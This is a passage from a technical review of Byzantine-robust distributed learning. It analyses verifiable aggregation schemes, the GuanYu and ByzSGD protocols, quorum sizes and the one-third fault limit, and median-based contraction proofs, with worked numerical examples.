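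Liao and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that a server could find a forgery that passes only by searching the whole space of possible vectors. The check compares two single numbers, and if these have l bits, a random forgery passes about once in 2ˡ tries. The server knows the true masked sum, so it can test forgeries privately before it sends one. With 32-bit numbers it would need about four billion tries on average, which is a lot for one training round but possible. With 128-bit numbers the attack would be infeasible. The security therefore depends on the length of the numbers and does not increase with the size of the model.

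The check adds little time or traffic. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, it takes each client about 0.17 seconds of an 8.8-second run and 8 of its 945 kilobytes of traffic. The check's traffic does not grow with model size. Generating masks takes 8.3 seconds, nearly all of the run. If that time grew in proportion to model size, ResNet-50 would need more than half an hour per step in this single-threaded Python prototype.

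EIFL also rounds the numbers to 16 bits, which lowers accuracy from 79.0% to 78.2% on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and from 99.1% to 97.4% on Federated EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Liao and colleagues consider this loss negligible, but the error rate on Federated EMNIST almost triples.

EIFL has two larger gaps. First, the server decides which clients count as having dropped out, and the clients verify the sum over the rest. A server can therefore ignore hospital C's messages and still pass the check as long as at least t clients remain. Second, EIFL assumes that clients follow the protocol. A single Byzantine client can control the sum by uploading an arbitrary update, as it can with averaging, and the result would still pass the check. If the client instead reports a false inner product, the check fails for everyone, and the clients may blame an honest server.

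### Proving that a robust rule was followed

To protect against corrupt workers too, the server has to prove that it applied a robust rule. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed such a rule with the computation needed for the proof in mind. Each client scales its update to a fixed length and sends it with the original length. The server checks the scaling and adds up the scaled updates. It measures each update's cosine similarity to the total, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It discards updates whose similarity is below a threshold and averages the rest at their original lengths.

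For the proof, each client publishes a commitment to every coordinate of its scaled update, and one to its original length. A commitment hides a number and prevents the client from changing it later. These are Pedersen commitments, which anyone can combine into a commitment to the sum without learning the individual numbers. The server receives the actual numbers and publishes three zero-knowledge proofs, which let a reader verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The proofs show that the inner products are correct, that the server kept exactly those updates that pass the threshold, and that the new model is the average of these updates. The threshold is public, but readers do not learn which updates the server rejected, or even how many. An attacker therefore gets less feedback for crafting updates that lie close to the threshold.

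This design prevents the selective omission that EIFL allows. All commitments go on a public, append-only bulletin board, and the proof has to cover every valid submission that was on the board at the deadline. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest using a blockchain as the board, which again requires consensus because the servers that maintain the board have to agree on its contents. The board can't store hashes in place of the commitments, because the verifier needs the commitments themselves. On the elliptic curve in the prototype, a commitment takes about 29 bytes, while a parameter usually takes 4, so each client would publish about seven times as much data as its gradient contains.

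The median would take much more computation to prove than the cosine filter. With 20 clients, the cosine filter needs 20 threshold comparisons. A proof must compare the median with 19 other values in every coordinate even to confirm one that the server has already found, which makes 1.9 million comparisons for a model with 100,000 parameters. Each comparison takes a lot of computation, because the proof must follow the same steps whatever the numbers are to avoid revealing anything about them. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, and Lesaignoux and colleagues consider both the median and Krum too computationally demanding to prove for large models.

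In their experiments, the simpler rule does not lose much accuracy. Across six attacks, three datasets and 10% to 40% malicious clients, accuracy with this rule fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the median, 4.1 for Krum and 1.8 for FLAegis, an earlier method of theirs that is impractical to prove. But the experiments cover only six attacks, whereas MDA and the median come with guarantees against any attack. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a Byzantine client could send an update in the popular direction and make it as long as the number format allows. The filter would accept it, and it could dominate the average.

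Proofs take minutes to generate and check, and they occupy hundreds of megabytes, even for the fairly small models in the tests. At five minutes per step, 1,000 steps of SGD would take three and a half days. The method is better suited to federated learning with many local steps per round. The experiments on handwritten characters, for example, needed only 30 rounds, which would take two and a half hours at five minutes each. Lesaignoux and colleagues have hospitals in mind, where collecting and preparing scans takes far longer.

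### Splitting trust between two servers

With two or more servers, each can check the others, so nobody has to publish a zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation. PRoVeFL, by Kasyap and colleagues, assumes that at least one server is honest. Clients encrypt their updates so that decryption requires all the servers. They also multiply the updates by a secret random number r and publish commitments to them. To run Krum, the servers compute the distances between encrypted updates and jointly decrypt the results, which are the true squared distances multiplied by r². Multiplying by r² preserves the order of the distances, so the servers can find the update Krum selects without learning the true distances. Each server also publishes evidence for its distances, which the others check against the clients' commitments. If a check fails, an honest server refuses to help with decryption and the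 round ends without a result.

PRoVeFL can run established robust rules, but the price depends heavily on the rule. For 100 clients, two servers and 100,000 parameters, Kasyap and colleagues report this much traffic:

| Rule | Traffic (gigabytes) |
|---|---|
| Limit on each update's length | 0.005 |
| FLTrust (compares updates with one from trusted data) | 0.26 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.3 |
| Krum | 13 |

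Krum takes so long because it compares every pair of clients, and 100 clients form 4,950 pairs. Kasyap and colleagues show that PRoVeFL is faster than older systems with several servers, but only for a simple limit on the size of each coordinate, so the result is little evidence of how long Krum would take. With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, each server needs 3.5 seconds to apply this limit, compared with 31 for ELSA and 458 for Prio.

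Using two servers does not always protect against a Byzantine one. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) splits each update w into w + ζ and w − ζ, where ζ is random noise, and sends one part to each server. If w is 5 and ζ is 12, the servers receive 17 and −7, whose average is 5. One server forms overlapping groups of clients and sends the other its sum for each group. The second server measures how far each group's average lies from the overall average. A client's score is the total of these distances over all its groups, and the servers keep the clients whose scores are closest to the median. Clients that repeatedly fail this test run out of credits and have to leave.

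This takes only 56 milliseconds and about 1.1 megabytes per round, and Herath and colleagues report good accuracy with up to 30% Byzantine clients. The overhead is low because DSFL makes a strong assumption, that its servers are honest but curious and do not collude. The paper's threat model includes this assumption, although the abstract suggests that DSFL no longer depends on it. DSFL fixes a flaw in an earlier system, LSFL, where one client and one server together could reconstruct everyone's updates. But two colluding servers can still recover any update by averaging its two parts, and nothing stops the server that announces the final model from announcing a different one. DSFL thus protects against corrupt workers and curious servers, but a Byzantine server has as much power over the model as in the single-server design.

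### When a server stops

A proof can expose a false result but cannot force a server to produce a correct one. The designs therefore differ most in what happens when a server goes silent:

| Design | Servers | Assumption about servers | Corrupt workers | If one server stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine replication | 3f + 1 | At most f are Byzantine | Any deterministic robust rule | Training continues |
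| EIFL (Liao and colleagues) | 1 | None for correctness | Not covered | Training stops |
| Cosine filter with proofs (Lesaignoux and colleagues) | 1 | None for correctness, given a reliable bulletin board | Covered in tests | Training stops |
| PRoVeFL (Kasyap and colleagues) | 2 or more | At least one is honest | Krum, trimmed mean and others | Training stops |
| DSFL (Herath and colleagues) | 2 | All follow the protocol and do not collude | Covered in tests | Training stops |

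With seven servers, PRoVeFL's result stays correct even if six are Byzantine, but any one server can stop training by withholding its part of the decryption. State machine replication with seven servers gives a correct result only if at most two are Byzantine, but those two cannot stop the other five from continuing.

If the server goes silent, workers that each keep their latest verified copy of the model can appoint a new server and continue from there, without trusting anything the old one sent. But they have to agree on when to give up on the old server, which model to continue from and which server comes next. PBFT's replicas must solve the same problem when they replace a leader. A consortium could therefore combine the two approaches by having one server do the heavy computation and prove its results, while a small group of replicas agrees only on hashes and on which machine is the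 server. The replicas would handle little data, but the proofs would take as much computation as before.

Proving robust rules might take less work if the workers did part of the job themselves. Wang and colleagues divide clients into groups called shards, use secure aggregation within each shard, and apply a robust rule to the shards' averages. In principle, each shard could verify its own sum with a method like EIFL's, and its members could sign the result. A shard with a corrupt client might sign a false sum, but the robust rule has to tolerate corrupt shards anyway. Every worker could then apply the rule to the signed sums, so nobody would have to prove a median. However, this would increase traffic. To tolerate ten corrupt clients, who may all be in different shards, the median needs 21 shards, so each worker would download 21 vectors per step, or 1.9 gigabytes for ResNet-50. FilterL2,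 the rule Wang and colleagues use, would need more than 120 shards.

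## GuanYu and the one-third limit

Consensus and proofs of correct aggregation are both ways to recreate one trustworthy server. Another option is to let the servers' models differ and apply robust aggregation to both the workers' gradients and the servers' models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues did this in May 2019 with GuanYu, the first protocol they knew of to tolerate Byzantine workers and Byzantine servers at the same time. In June 2020 they replaced the GuanYu paper, *SGD: Decentralized Byzantine Resilience*, with one on its successor, ByzSGD.

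### Three rounds per step

Training with one server takes two communication rounds per step, and GuanYu takes three:

1. Each server sends its model to every worker. A worker waits for a quorum of models, takes their coordinate-wise median and estimates the gradient at that point.
2. Each worker sends its gradient to every server. A server waits for a quorum of gradients, combines them with Multi-Krum and updates its own model.
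3. Each server sends its updated model to the other servers, waits for a quorum of models and replaces its own with their coordinate-wise median.

The median in the first round prevents a Byzantine server from choosing the model a worker trains on, and Multi-Krum limits the influence of Byzantine workers. The third round keeps the correct servers' models from drifting apart, a problem that doesn't arise with a single server. Two correct servers may receive different sets of gradients, and a Byzantine worker may send them different vectors, so their updates differ slightly. If their values for one parameter moved apart by 0.01 at every step, they would differ by 10 after 1,000 steps, and a gradient computed near one model would be useless for updating the other.

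### One step with 6 servers and 18 workers

Suppose there are six servers, one of them Byzantine, and 18 workers, five of them Byzantine. A machine collecting models waits for five, and a machine collecting gradients waits for 13. The model has a single parameter, and after earlier steps the correct servers, A to E, hold values between 1.0 and 1.4.

In the first round, a worker that hears from B, C, D, E and the Byzantine server might receive 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 9, which have a median of 1.3. Another worker might hear from A, B, C, D and the Byzantine server, which sends it −9, and get a median of 1.1. Every correct worker gets a median between 1.1 and 1.3, whatever the Byzantine server sends and whichever five models arrive first.

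Suppose the correct workers' gradients in the second round lie between 1.7 and 2.3. In the worst case, a server's 13 gradients include all five Byzantine ones. Multi-Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its 13 − 5 − 2 = 6 nearest neighbours. A correct gradient has seven other correct ones within 0.6 of it, so its score is at most 6 · 0.6² = 2.16. If the Byzantine workers all send 20, the six nearest neighbours of each Byzantine gradient are the four identical ones and two correct ones at least 17.7 away, so its score is at least 2 · 17.7², or about 627. Multi-Krum therefore excludes the Byzantine gradients. The Byzantine workers could get a value such as 2.3 accepted, but it would do little damage.

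Each server subtracts 0.1 times its aggregated gradient from its own model:

| Server | Model before | Aggregated gradient | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.99 |
| D | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| E | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.21 |

The gradients are not computed at exactly the models they update. Server A's value was 1.0, but no correct worker computed a gradient at 1.0. The mismatch is small as long as the servers' models stay close together.

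In the third round, each server takes the median of five models, of which at most one is Byzantine. The result lies between 0.90 and 1.10 on every correct server, so the spread falls from 0.40 to at most 0.20. But if two correct servers had been at 0.81 and three at 1.21, unlucky deliveries could have left the spread unchanged, so GuanYu's proof has to show that the median brings the servers' models closer together over time.

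The step takes 108 messages from servers to workers, 108 back and 30 between servers. That makes 246 messages, each as long as the model, compared with 36 for a single server with 18 workers.

### Quorum sizes

GuanYu needs at least 3f + 3 machines of each kind, and each quorum must contain between 2f + 3 and n − f messages. The example uses the minimum number of each kind, since 6 = 3 · 1 + 3 and 18 = 3 · 5 + 3. At the minimum, the two limits on the quorum are equal, so the quorums must be 5 and 13 messages.

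The lower limit comes from Multi-Krum. Given 2f + 3 gradients, it compares each gradient with its f + 1 nearest neighbours. At most f − 1 of a Byzantine gradient's neighbours are also Byzantine, so at least two must be correct, and a tight cluster of false gradients cannot be selected only because its members are close to each other. The median needs 2f + 1 models, so GuanYu's quorum of servers is two larger than the median requires. ByzSGD later reduced this margin to one.

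If there are more machines than the minimum, the designer can choose the quorum. With 24 workers, of which five may be Byzantine, a server may wait for anything from 13 to 19 gradients. A smaller quorum is faster but tolerates less noise in the gradients. By the formula for Krum given earlier, with the quorum q in place of n, the noise may be at most 0.05 times the length of the true gradient when q = 13, and 0.09 times when q = 19. Noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so a quorum of 13 needs batches about three times as large as a quorum of 19 for the same guarantee.

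The seven hospitals, each with one server and one worker, could tolerate one Byzantine server and one Byzantine worker, with quorums of five or six. Tolerating two of each would require nine hospitals. The limits for servers and workers are separate. With 6 servers and 18 workers, GuanYu tolerates one Byzantine server and five Byzantine workers, but not two Byzantine servers, even if every worker is correct.

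### Where the one-third limit comes from

On an asynchronous network, a machine can wait for at most n − f messages and needs at least 2f + 1 to be sure of a correct majority. So n must be at least 3f + 1, which means f must be less than n/3. This is the one-third limit. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) uses the same count to explain why PBFT needs 3f + 1 replicas. GuanYu's 3f + 3 follows in the same way from Multi-Krum's 2f + 3. Small systems therefore stay well short of one third. GuanYu tolerates 17% Byzantine machines in a system of 6, 28% in a system of 18, and 30% in a system of 33.

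The count shows that taking a majority fails with 3f machines. No other rule works either, at least if the machines have only each other's vectors to go by, as a case with three machines shows. Suppose A and B are correct and start with the values 0 and 1, and C is Byzantine. The correct machines must bring their values closer together, but if they all start with the same value, they must keep it. C tells A that its value is 0 and tells B that it is 1, while the messages between A and B are delayed. As far as A can tell, B may be a silent Byzantine machine, in which case the correct machines A and C both started with 0. A therefore has to finish with 0. By the same reasoning, B has to finish with 1, so their values are no closer than before. Replacing each machine with f machines extends the argument to n = 3f.

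El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, prove the general result. They define averaging agreement, in which correct machines bring their vectors together while staying near the average of their starting vectors. No asynchronous protocol can achieve this when n ≤ 3f. They also prove that learning from machines with different data is equivalent to averaging agreement, so it has the same limit.

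The theorem does not quite prove the paper's claim that GuanYu is optimal. GuanYu assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution, so a worker could ignore everyone else and train a reasonable model alone, or reject a false model because its loss on local data is too high. Workers training alone would generally end up with different models, so this would not solve the whole problem. Still, because workers can use their own data in these ways, one third is a firm limit for protocols that judge vectors only by comparing them, but not necessarily for every way of training on identically distributed data.

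All these counts assume that f is known and that failures are independent. If all six servers run the same software, one security hole can make all six Byzantine. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend giving each replica a different implementation, operating system and administrator password.

### What changes when delays have a bound

On a synchronous network, every message from a correct machine arrives before a known deadline, so a machine can wait until then and treat any sender that misses it as faulty. If s machines are silent, at most f − s of the n − s that replied are Byzantine, so silence only weakens the adversary. The hardest case is therefore when all n machines reply. A correct majority then requires n ≥ 2f + 1, and Multi-Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3.

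| f | Median, bounded delays (2f + 1) | Multi-Krum, bounded delays (2f + 3) | Correct majority, unbounded delays (3f + 1) | GuanYu (3f + 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 21 | 23 | 31 | 33 |

With bounded delays, 18 workers could include seven Byzantine ones instead of five.

A correct majority of servers is not always enough to make their models converge. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* gives n > 2f as the requirement for combining models robustly on a synchronous network, but this only keeps each median within the range of the correct models. In the earlier example of equivocation, with correct models 1 and 3, the Byzantine third server could keep the medians at 1 and 3 forever by sending a low value to one correct server and a high value to the other. If there were also a third correct server,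 with the model 2, each median would be the average of the middle two of four numbers. The medians would then lie between 1.5 and 2.5, and the gap would halve.

The alternative is to prevent equivocation. One of the algorithms in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* uses reliable broadcast, a sub-protocol that makes every correct machine accept the same vector from a given sender. When delays are bounded, this algorithm needs only 2f + 1 machines, but the broadcasts require many extra messages.

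Relying on a deadline also lets an attacker do harm by delaying correct machines. Suppose 11 workers, five of them Byzantine, send gradients to servers that use the median. If the attacker delays one correct worker past the deadline, the servers receive five correct and five Byzantine gradients, so the correct ones are no longer a majority. Castro and Liskov warn against depending on synchrony because slowing a machine down is generally easier than taking control of it. The extra f machines that GuanYu needs protect against this attack.

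### The assumption that models align

GuanYu's convergence proof relies on mostly standard conditions, such as a smooth loss and gradients with little noise. It also requires an unusual condition that the correct servers' models eventually become roughly aligned, meaning that they lie close to a single straight line in parameter space.

The coordinate-wise median is much easier to analyse when the models are aligned. The models (0, 0, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (3, 6, 3) lie on a line, and their median is the middle one, just as for single numbers. If the models are not aligned, the median can be a model that is not a weighted average of them, even without a Byzantine server. For example, the median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), which is outside the triangle they form.

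To support the assumption, El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018), a study of how the minima of a neural network's loss are connected. Draxler and colleagues trained ten models for each of several image classifiers, starting each model from different random values. They then joined pairs of trained models with a chain of intermediate models and adjusted the intermediate models to lower their loss, keeping the trained pair fixed. For modern networks, they found paths along which the loss stayed almost as low as at the ends. This suggests that good models form one connected region rather than lying in separate valleys.

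That supports alignment only indirectly, because a connected region need not be straight. Draxler and colleagues had to bend their paths to keep the loss low. In a typical run, bending and refining a path cut its highest loss about tenfold. Their models also came from separate training runs, whereas GuanYu's servers exchange models at every step. The result might even count against the assumption, since in a flat region the gradient does little to push stray models back towards a line.

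Nobody can check alignment in advance, because it depends on the path training takes, which depends on the data, the random batches and the attack. The assumption requires alignment only "eventually", with no deadline, so a run whose models are not aligned after 1,000 steps does not disprove it. An operator also cannot measure alignment reliably during a real attack, because the assumption concerns only the correct servers and nobody knows which ones those are.

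*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, which shares three of GuanYu's four authors, criticised a related requirement six months later. It describes GuanYu as assuming a bound on the distance between correct servers' models, and says that this assumption cannot be met in some cases. ByzSGD replaces the alignment assumption with one about which messages arrive.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

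El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested GuanYu on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The model was a convolutional network with 1.75 million parameters (about 7 megabytes). They used up to 18 workers and 6 servers, as in the example above, with up to five Byzantine workers and one Byzantine server.

Under attack, ordinary TensorFlow, which averages gradients on a single trusted server, failed to learn, but GuanYu still converged. Without an attack, GuanYu needed about as many steps as the non-robust version to reach a given accuracy.

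*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* later found that, with no Byzantine machines present, GuanYu's final accuracy was about 5% below TensorFlow's. The gap was larger with smaller batches. The comparison used five servers, but the 3f + 3 rule requires six for f = 1.

The experiment is encouraging, but it does not confirm the proof. When El-Mhamdi and colleagues later measured the noise for ByzSGD, no batch size met Multi-Krum's requirement, so GuanYu's runs on a similar task probably did not meet the conditions of its own theorem. GuanYu may well work under weaker conditions, but a few attacks on one small network cannot show that it withstands every attack.

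El-Mhamdi and colleagues put the overhead of Byzantine resilience at about 30%, measured against their own non-robust build rather than ordinary TensorFlow. They report that this build was itself 65% slower than TensorFlow, which took 268 seconds to reach 60% accuracy. If both percentages mean extra time, the non-robust build took about 440 seconds and GuanYu about 575, or 2.1 times as long as TensorFlow. If the 30% is instead a loss in updates per second, GuanYu took about 2.4 times as long.

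Comparing two versions of the same build is a reasonable way to separate the overhead of replication and robust rules from the overhead of less polished software. But some of the 65% overhead may also be due to security. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* describes a similar build, in which TensorFlow only computes gradients and updates on each machine, and separate code sends the vectors over the network. In TensorFlow's usual design, machines share one computation graph, which can give a Byzantine machine access to the memory of correct ones. A user who switches from ordinary TensorFlow to GuanYu has to give up that shared graph, so their training is slowed by the communication as well as by the robust rules.

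## How the median pulls diverging servers together

GuanYu's proof assumes that the correct servers' models lie close to a line, which nobody can check in advance. For ByzSGD, El-Mhamdi and colleagues kept the coordinate-wise median but proved in another way that it brings the servers' models together. They call the median step Distributed Median-based Contraction (DMC). The new proof makes no assumption about how the models are arranged, but it assumes that message delays are partly random.

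### One exchange of models

In an exchange, as in GuanYu's third round, each server collects q models, including its own, and replaces its model with their coordinate-wise median. The quorum q must be at least 2f + 2, one more than a correct majority requires.

The extra model helps a server whose own value is extreme. Suppose f = 1 and a correct server holds the value 0 while the other correct servers hold 1. With a quorum of three, the server might have its own 0, a correct 1 and a false −9. The median is 0, so the server doesn't move. With a quorum of four, it receives another 1. The median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two, so −9, 0, 1 and 1 give 0.5. The server moves halfway towards the other correct servers despite the false value.

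Training pushes the models apart again between exchanges. ByzSGD's convergence proof first has to show that the exchange reduces this drift, and then compare that reduction with the drift training adds.

### Measuring drift one coordinate at a time

The obvious measure of drift is the largest ordinary distance between two correct servers' models. Unfortunately, an exchange can increase it. Take six servers, one of them Byzantine, with a quorum of four and these correct models:

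- A: (1, 0, 0)
- B: (0, 1, 0)
- C: (0, 0, 1)
- D and E: (1, 1, 1)

No two of these models are more than √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Suppose A uses its own model, those of B and C, and a false model (−9, −9, −9). The values in each coordinate are −9, 0, 0 and 1, whose median is 0, so A's new model is (0, 0, 0). D uses its own model, those of A and E, and a false model (9, 9, 9), which gives (1, 1, 1). A and D are now √3 ≈ 1.73 apart, although both followed the protocol.

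El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore measure the drift differently. For each coordinate, they take the gap between the largest and smallest correct values, which they call the coordinate-wise diameter. They then add up the gaps:

Δ = Σᵢ (maxⱼ θⱼ[i] − minⱼ θⱼ[i])

Here θⱼ[i] is coordinate i of the model on correct server j. In the example, Δ is 3 before the exchange and cannot be more than 3 afterwards. The ordinary distance between two correct models is never greater than Δ, so if Δ tends to zero, the distances do too. In the other direction, Δ is at most d times the largest distance, because no single coordinate can differ by more than the whole vector does. (El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with the looser factor d^1.5.)

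### Why the drift cannot grow

The first lemma states that an exchange never increases Δ, whatever the Byzantine servers send and whichever models arrive first.

In any one coordinate, let a and b be the smallest and largest correct values before the exchange. A server aggregates q ≥ 2f + 2 values, of which at most f are false, so at most f values are below a and at most f are above b. The middle value, or both middle values if q is even, must therefore lie between a and b, and so must the median. This is true of every correct server, so the new gap is at most b − a. Summing these gaps over all coordinates proves the lemma.

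The proof treats each coordinate separately, so it still works if a Byzantine server sends a low value in one coordinate and a high value in the next. But it shows only that the new models stay inside the box that the correct values span. The lemma doesn't guarantee that the loss is low at a corner of that box, such as (0, 0, 0) above.

### When the drift shrinks

Training keeps adding drift, so an exchange must reduce Δ as well as keep it from growing. The second lemma states that an exchange does reduce Δ on average. The proof depends on finding one favourable delivery pattern, where a delivery pattern is a complete list of which correct models each correct server receives in time.

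Suppose again that the correct servers' values in one coordinate range from a to b, and that at least q − f of these servers are in the lower half, where the midpoint (a + b)/2 separates the halves. In the favourable pattern, each correct server receives correct models only from itself and a fixed group of q − f servers in the lower half.

The worst case is a server that itself holds b and receives f false values above b. With q = 2f + 2, its sorted list ends with its own value b and then the f false ones. Its median is the average of b and the largest value from the lower half, so it is at most

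½ · (b + (a + b)/2) = b − (b − a)/4

With a larger quorum, false values make up a smaller share of the list, so the bound still holds. Every correct server now has a value between a and b − (b − a)/4, so the gap has shrunk by at least a quarter. If the upper half has enough servers instead, the same argument puts every correct server's value between a + (b − a)/4 and b.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every delivery pattern has at least some fixed probability ρ > 0. The favourable pattern therefore occurs with probability at least ρ, and in all other cases the first lemma prevents growth. The expected gap is at most

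ρ · ¾(b − a) + (1 − ρ)(b − a) = (1 − ρ/4)(b − a)

Different coordinates may need different favourable patterns, but their expected values can be summed, so each exchange also multiplies the expected value of Δ by at most 1 − ρ/4. The Byzantine servers can't choose which pattern occurs, though they may see it before choosing their false models.

### A network that keeps the servers apart

If the adversary can choose the delivery pattern, the drift may never shrink. Suppose the six servers hold a single parameter. Servers A to E are correct and hold the values 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, while F is Byzantine. The table shows two delivery patterns with a quorum of four.

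| Server | Before | Favourable delivery | After | Unfavourable delivery | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A, C, D, F | 0.25 to 0.75 | A, B, C, and −9 from F | 0 |
| B | 0 | B, C, D, F | 0.25 to 0.75 | A, B, C, and −9 from F | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | A, C, D, F | 0.25 to 0.75 | A, C, D, and 0.5 from F | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | A, C, D, F | 0.25 to 0.75 | C, D, E, and 9 from F | 1 |
| E | 1 | A, C, E, F | 0.25 to 0.75 | C, D, E, and 9 from F | 1 |

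In the favourable pattern, each server has the correct values 0, 0.5 and 1, plus one value from F. If F sends a very low number, the median is 0.25, and if F sends a very high one, the median is 0.75. The spread falls from 1 to at most 0.5.

In the unfavourable pattern, A and B take the median of −9, 0, 0 and 0.5, which is 0, while D and E take the median of 0.5, 1, 1 and 9, which is 1. All five servers end the exchange with the values they started with, so the same deliveries can recur at every later exchange and keep the spread at 1 forever. F could produce the same result with plausible values, by sending 0 to A and B and 1 to D and E.

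Waiting for more models does not solve the problem. With six servers and f = 1, a server can wait for at most five models. Server A could then receive 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and −9, whose median is 0, and server D could receive 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 9, whose median is 1.

An asynchronous network allows all of this. Every message between correct servers arrives eventually, but some arrive after the recipient has filled its quorum, and a model that is late for one exchange can't be used in the next. The network isn't partitioned, since C's model reaches everyone on time. So the ByzSGD paper's milder condition, that no pattern of partitions among correct servers lasts forever, isn't enough, and the proof needs random delivery, which is a stronger assumption than asynchrony. ByzSGD works without any bound on message delays, but not if an adversary controls them. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi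 and colleagues name this assumption as a difference between ByzSGD and their later work, which doesn't need it.

The assumption has to cover every pattern because the favourable patterns change with the servers' values and differ between coordinates. It also has to hold with the same ρ throughout training, because the servers might stop converging if the probability of a favourable pattern could fall towards zero.

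### The guaranteed rate and a typical one

Even when delivery is random, the proof guarantees only very slow progress. In the example, each correct server uses its own model plus two or three of the other four correct ones, depending on whether F's model arrives in time. There are six ways to choose two and four ways to choose three, so each server has ten possible deliveries, and the five correct servers together have 10⁵ delivery patterns. The probabilities of these patterns add up to 1, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵.

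The proof therefore guarantees, at best, that each exchange multiplies the expected spread by 1 − 0.0000025, so it takes about 277,000 exchanges to guarantee that the spread halves. In their experiments, El-Mhamdi and colleagues had the servers exchange models every 333 steps. At that rate, 277,000 exchanges would take 92 million steps, while the runs they plot last about 1,400 steps.

This bound is a poor guide to typical behaviour, because the proof relies on only one favourable pattern per coordinate and many others also help. Suppose all 100,000 patterns are equally likely and F always sends the values that keep the servers furthest apart. In 38,926 of the patterns, F can keep the spread at 1, but in the other 61,074 the spread must fall. On average, the largest spread F can achieve after one exchange is about 0.82. If later exchanges reduced the spread at the same rate, it would halve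 in four exchanges instead of 277,000.

Real networks are probably somewhere in between. Delays vary, but nearby machines tend to answer first. If hospitals A and B are in one city and D and E in another, A and B will usually hear from each other before they hear from D or E, much as in the unfavourable pattern. If their models also differ by city, a Byzantine server that answers quickly could keep the two pairs apart for a long time. An attacker who can slow down the connection between the cities could keep them apart for as long as the slowdown lasts.

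El-Mhamdi and colleagues did not test an attacker that combines equivocation with well-timed delays. They ran ByzSGD with one Byzantine server, using the three attacks described earlier (reversed, random and slightly enlarged weights) and a fourth that sets a random 10% of the weights to zero. Training reached high accuracy each time, which supports the view that the median works well on an ordinary network. However, the Byzantine server did not tailor its false values to each recipient, and the attacker did not control the delays.

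### How many servers the proof needs

The 2020 version of the ByzSGD paper is inconsistent about the number of servers. The main text requires n ≥ 3f + 2. This matches its limits on the quorum, 2f + 2 ≤ q ≤ n − f, which leave no possible quorum if n is any smaller. The appendix lists n ≥ 3f + 1 among its definitions. The contraction proof then assumes that the quorum is at most half the number of correct servers:

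2f + 2 ≤ q ≤ (n − f)/2

This requires n ≥ 5f + 4, so fewer than a fifth of the servers may be Byzantine, instead of nearly a third. With f = 1, that means nine servers instead of five.

The proof doesn't need that many. The favourable pattern requires q − f correct servers on one side of the midpoint, which is f + 2 when q = 2f + 2. The larger side always has at least half of the correct servers, so 2f + 3 correct servers are enough, or 3f + 3 servers in total. The example has exactly that number, and one side always has at least three of its five correct servers.

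With 3f + 2 servers, the correct ones could split evenly, with f + 1 on each side, and the published step would fail. A small change repairs it. The repaired step starts with a group of f + 1 correct servers on the lower side, assuming that side has at least that many. It then uses a delivery pattern in which every server outside the group receives the models of all f + 1 members, and every member receives the models of the other f members and one from outside the group. Each server's list then contains at least f + 1 values from the lower half, at most one correct value from the upper half and up to f false ones. The median is again at most b − (b − a)/4, so the spread still shrinks by a quarter. The main text's figure of 3f + 2 is therefore right, given random delivery, and the condition with half the correct servers is stricter than necessary.

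In the 2022 journal version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues state the requirement as n > 3f + 1, which means at least 3f + 2 servers. They call the result "asymptotically optimal" instead of "optimal", as in the 2020 version. The new wording is more accurate because 3f + 2 is one server above the theoretical minimum, a difference that matters less as f grows.

One of the 2020 experiments uses ten servers and allows for up to three Byzantine ones, but f = 3 requires 11. With ten servers, a machine can wait for at most seven models, but the proof needs eight. All the servers in that experiment were honest, so it measured speed and did not test resilience.

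More servers also weaken the guaranteed rate. With five servers, f = 1 and a quorum of four, there are 256 delivery patterns, and in the best case the spread is guaranteed to halve in about 710 exchanges. With the nine servers that the appendix calls for, there are about 10¹⁴ patterns, and at one exchange per second the guaranteed halving would take more than eight million years. This slow rate reflects the method of proof more than the system, because the proof relies on a single pattern, which makes less sense as the number of patterns grows.

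### Trimming instead of taking the median

Computer scientists had solved a simpler version of this problem decades earlier, without random delivery. In approximate agreement, each machine starts with a number, and the correct machines have to finish with numbers that are close together and within the range of their starting values. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), suggest clock synchronisation and sensor readings as uses. On an asynchronous network, their algorithm repeats three steps:

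1. Each machine sends its value to every machine and waits for n − f values, counting its own.
2. It discards the f smallest and the f largest values.
3. It takes the smallest remaining value and every 2f-th value after it, and averages them.

With at least 5f + 1 machines, this at least halves the spread in every round, whatever the adversary does with the delays.

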